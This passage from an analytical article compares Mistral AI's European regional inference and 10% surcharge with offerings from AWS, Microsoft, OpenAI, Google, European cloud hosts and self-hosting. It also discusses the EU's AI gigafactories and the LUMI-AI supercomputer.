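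The new models will run on Mantle, an inference system for which Amazon promises "Zero Operator Access", meaning that its staff can't access customers' data. If that is true, it could also matter legally, because American orders reach only data that a provider possesses or controls.

Customers can also run open models themselves on machines rented in the Sovereign Cloud, but some of those machines have too little memory for the largest models. In May AWS (2026) added servers with up to eight Nvidia L4 chips, each with 24 gigabytes of memory, for a total of up to 192 gigabytes. GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes, nearly eight times as much, and even a version compressed to a quarter of that size would need about twice the memory of the largest of these servers. A model with 30 billion weights would fit easily and could summarise an insurer's letters, but it would be a poor substitute for GLM-5.2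 in long programming tasks.

If Mistral's open models do arrive, a German ministry could run a French model on an American company's European cloud. Mistral would gain a user but lose the hosting income meant to help pay for its data centres.

### Microsoft's range

According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview*, Microsoft customers using OpenAI's models can let requests run worldwide, restrict them to an EU or US zone, or choose one of up to 27 local regions. The local option gives customers more precise control over location than Mistral's choice between two continents.

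Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises on software contracts, reports that Microsoft promises 99.9% uptime each month but gives only a small credit for missing the target. It adds that a model can reject most calls with a "Too Many Requests" error and still count as available. Its clients' most common problem was slow answers, which the promise doesn't cover. A bank comparing Microsoft's 99.9% with Mistral's would therefore need both suppliers' definitions of uptime.

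Microsoft's strongest offer for a ministry is probably the disconnected version of Azure Local, which runs on the ministry's own servers.

### Open models on other European clouds

A customer that wants a European operator and is content with an open model has many alternatives to Mistral. Several European cloud companies host open models, including Scaleway and OVHcloud in France, evroc in Sweden and T-Systems in Germany. Most European hosts of GLM-5.3 are also cheaper than Mistral.

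Not all of these companies need a separate regional product. If a host has data centres only in Sweden, it handles every request there, and the bank pays no surcharge for this. The bank can't choose an American region, but it may not want one. It should still ask where the host keeps its logs and whether it uses foreign sub-processors, as it should with Mistral.

Reliability is a weaker point, and some hosts may run compressed models. A large bank could deal with both problems by signing with two hosts and testing each one's answers.

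American clouds also compete to host other developers' models. Google's catalogue includes GLM-5.2, several DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium 3. Such hosting is therefore not unusual, though Mistral can combine it with French ownership.

### Running the weights on its own machines

Self-hosting gives the customer the most control. Nobody else handles the data, and the customer decides when to move to a new version.

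The cost depends mainly on how busy the machines are. GLM-5.3 needs roughly eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to hold the full model and leave some memory for customers' requests. Mensch's figures for a gigawatt imply about $20,000 a year per chip, including power and the building, so eight would cost about $160,000 a year. The company from the earlier example, which sends 1.4 billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back, would pay Mistral about $37,500 a year for GLM-5.3 on the European endpoint.

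Self-hosting would therefore cost that company more than four times as much. The two options would break even at about 6 billion input tokens and 850 million output tokens a month. A second set of chips, to keep the service running if the first fails, would double the break-even volume. A bank would also pay more per chip than a company that buys thousands, and would have to hire engineers to run the model.

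A large bank with thousands of programmers might well reach that volume. A small ministry wouldn't, but it could run a smaller model on one or two chips. Many customers could also keep their most sensitive work on their own machines and send the rest to a host.

### Whether Mistral is the only one

Mistral AI calls itself "the only European AI lab" with both a choice of processing region and an SLA-backed service level. The claim would be false without the word "European", because OpenAI also offers both. Its Scale Tier, which lets customers buy capacity in advance, has a 99.9% uptime SLA, and OpenAI lists it among the features that work with data residency.

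OpenAI's combination is expensive and a little dated, though. According to OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, only enterprise customers can buy it, and they must buy each unit for at least 30 days. The newest model on the price table is GPT-5.5, which costs $750 a day for a unit of 50,000 tokens per minute, or at least $22,500 for the minimum term. That price includes a promised minimum speed, and Mistral's public documentation contains no such promise. Customers can't use Fast mode, the quicker pay-as-you-go service, for GPT-6 Astra in Europe. Fast mode carries no promise about speed for that model anywhere, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*.

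The words "AI lab" exclude another group of competitors, European cloud companies that host models without developing them. That leaves a short list of European developers that sell their own large language models through an API. Mistral may well be the only one with both services, but outsiders can't easily confirm this because a smaller lab could offer the same terms in private contracts.

Even if it is true, the claim matters little to most buyers. A European bank needs a European region but doesn't need a choice of two, and it can get an uptime promise from companies that aren't labs. Mistral's more distinctive advantage is that it develops a leading open model, operates many of the machines and has a French parent. None of the American suppliers has a French parent, and a host such as Scaleway doesn't have a comparable model of its own.

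### A 10% surcharge is normal

Mistral's 10% surcharge for regional inference is the same as its largest rivals'. OpenAI adds 10% for regional processing of models released since 5 March 2026, and Anthropic adds 10% for inference restricted to the United States. Google introduced its 10% surcharge on 1 July 2026, six weeks before Mistral's announcement. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a million input tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash at $1.50 with global processing and $1.65 otherwise. The surcharge is also 10% for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to eWeek's *Google Targets AI Sticker Shock*.

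Amazon is a partial exception. It adds no surcharge for keeping a request within the EU, but it charges less for some models on its global route, so keeping a request in the EU can still cost more.

A global supplier has good reason to charge more for keeping requests in one region, because it can't send European requests to idle machines in America or Asia when Europe is busy. Mistral has less reason to charge more, because its announced sites are all in Europe. It may simply have adopted the market rate.

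Suppliers also charge similar premiums for priority. Mistral charges 1.75 times its list price, Google 1.8 times for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and OpenAI twice its standard rate for GPT-6.2. Google multiplies the regional and priority charges together, so priority input outside the global region costs $2.97 ($1.50 × 1.8 × 1.1). If Mistral did the same, the customer with $1,000 of usage would pay $1,925, the higher of the two possible bills.

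The choice of model affects the bill far more than the region does. For the company in the example, a month of European processing would cost about $3,100 with GLM-5.3 at Mistral, $4,000 with Mistral Medium 3.5, $4,300 with Gemini 3.5 Flash at Google and $26,400 with GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI. The models differ in quality and use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so these prices aren't directly comparable.

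### The EU's gigafactories

The EU wants to increase the supply of computing capacity. By the end of July 2026 it had opened a call for up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips each (Hsiao, 2026, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*). When the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced the programme in February 2025, she planned five, with €20 billion of support.

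The EU now hopes for more than €30 billion of investment, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. Up to €10 billion would come from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. Part of the public money depends on negotiations over the next long-term EU budget, so the total is not yet secured. France, which wants to host a site, plans to contribute €100 million.

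At Mensch's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, €30 billion would pay for roughly 700 MW, or about 100 MW at each of seven sites. The whole programme would then be smaller than the gigawatt Mistral hopes to have by 2030. The comparison is approximate, because Mensch's figure covers five years of investment and the EU may count costs differently, but it shows how ambitious Mistral's target is for a single company.

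Start-ups, smaller firms, research centres, industrial companies and public administrations would be able to use the gigafactories, mainly to develop, train and improve advanced models. Running a model to answer a bank's day-to-day requests is a different service, though a bank might train a model at a gigafactory and run it elsewhere.

The AION consortium, which includes Orange and Capgemini, has announced a bid, but Mistral doesn't appear to have done so. Mistral could still become a supplier or a user if a French bid won.

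### LUMI-AI

The LUMI-AI supercomputer is smaller but much further along. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* that it will cost €387.8 million and go into service in Kajaani, northern Finland, in the second half of 2027. EuroHPC, which coordinates Europe's publicly funded supercomputers, is paying half, and Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland are sharing the rest.

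The machine should have about ten times the AI capacity of the existing LUMI supercomputer. At Mensch's price per gigawatt, its cost would pay for about 9 MW, close to the size of Mistral's site at Les Ulis. Researchers and companies in the consortium's six countries will be able to use the machine. France and Germany aren't among them, so the Munich insurer would probably have to apply through EuroHPC.

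LUMI-AI would be unsuitable for the insurer's claims letters anyway, because supercomputers normally run large jobs from a queue and a claims department needs an answer within seconds. It is better suited to a Finnish start-up that wants to train a model and can't afford to rent chips for months.

Its hardware is partly European. Bull, a French company that the state bought from Atos in March, is building the system and supplying both the liquid cooling and the connections between processors. The AI chips come from AMD, which is American, so the project reduces Europe's reliance on Nvidia but not on the United States.

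### Competition for money, chips and customers

Public sites mostly complement Mistral's plan for the next few years. They give researchers and small companies computing time they might not be able to buy, and some of the models trained there will later need a host. Mistral could host them, since its platform is open to other developers' models.

The gigafactories could become competitors around 2030. Mistral's joint campus at Fouju is due to open its first buildings almost three years after it was announced. If the EU chose the winning gigafactory bids in early 2027 and the sites took as long to build, the first would open near the end of 2029, when Mistral would be trying to find customers for its gigawatt of capacity. Industrial companies could then compare Mistral's prices with those of a subsidised site.

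The EU and Mistral would start competing for money earlier. The EU needs at least €20 billion from private investors, and Mistral needs tens of billions from many of the same banks and funds. They would also compete for scarce chips.
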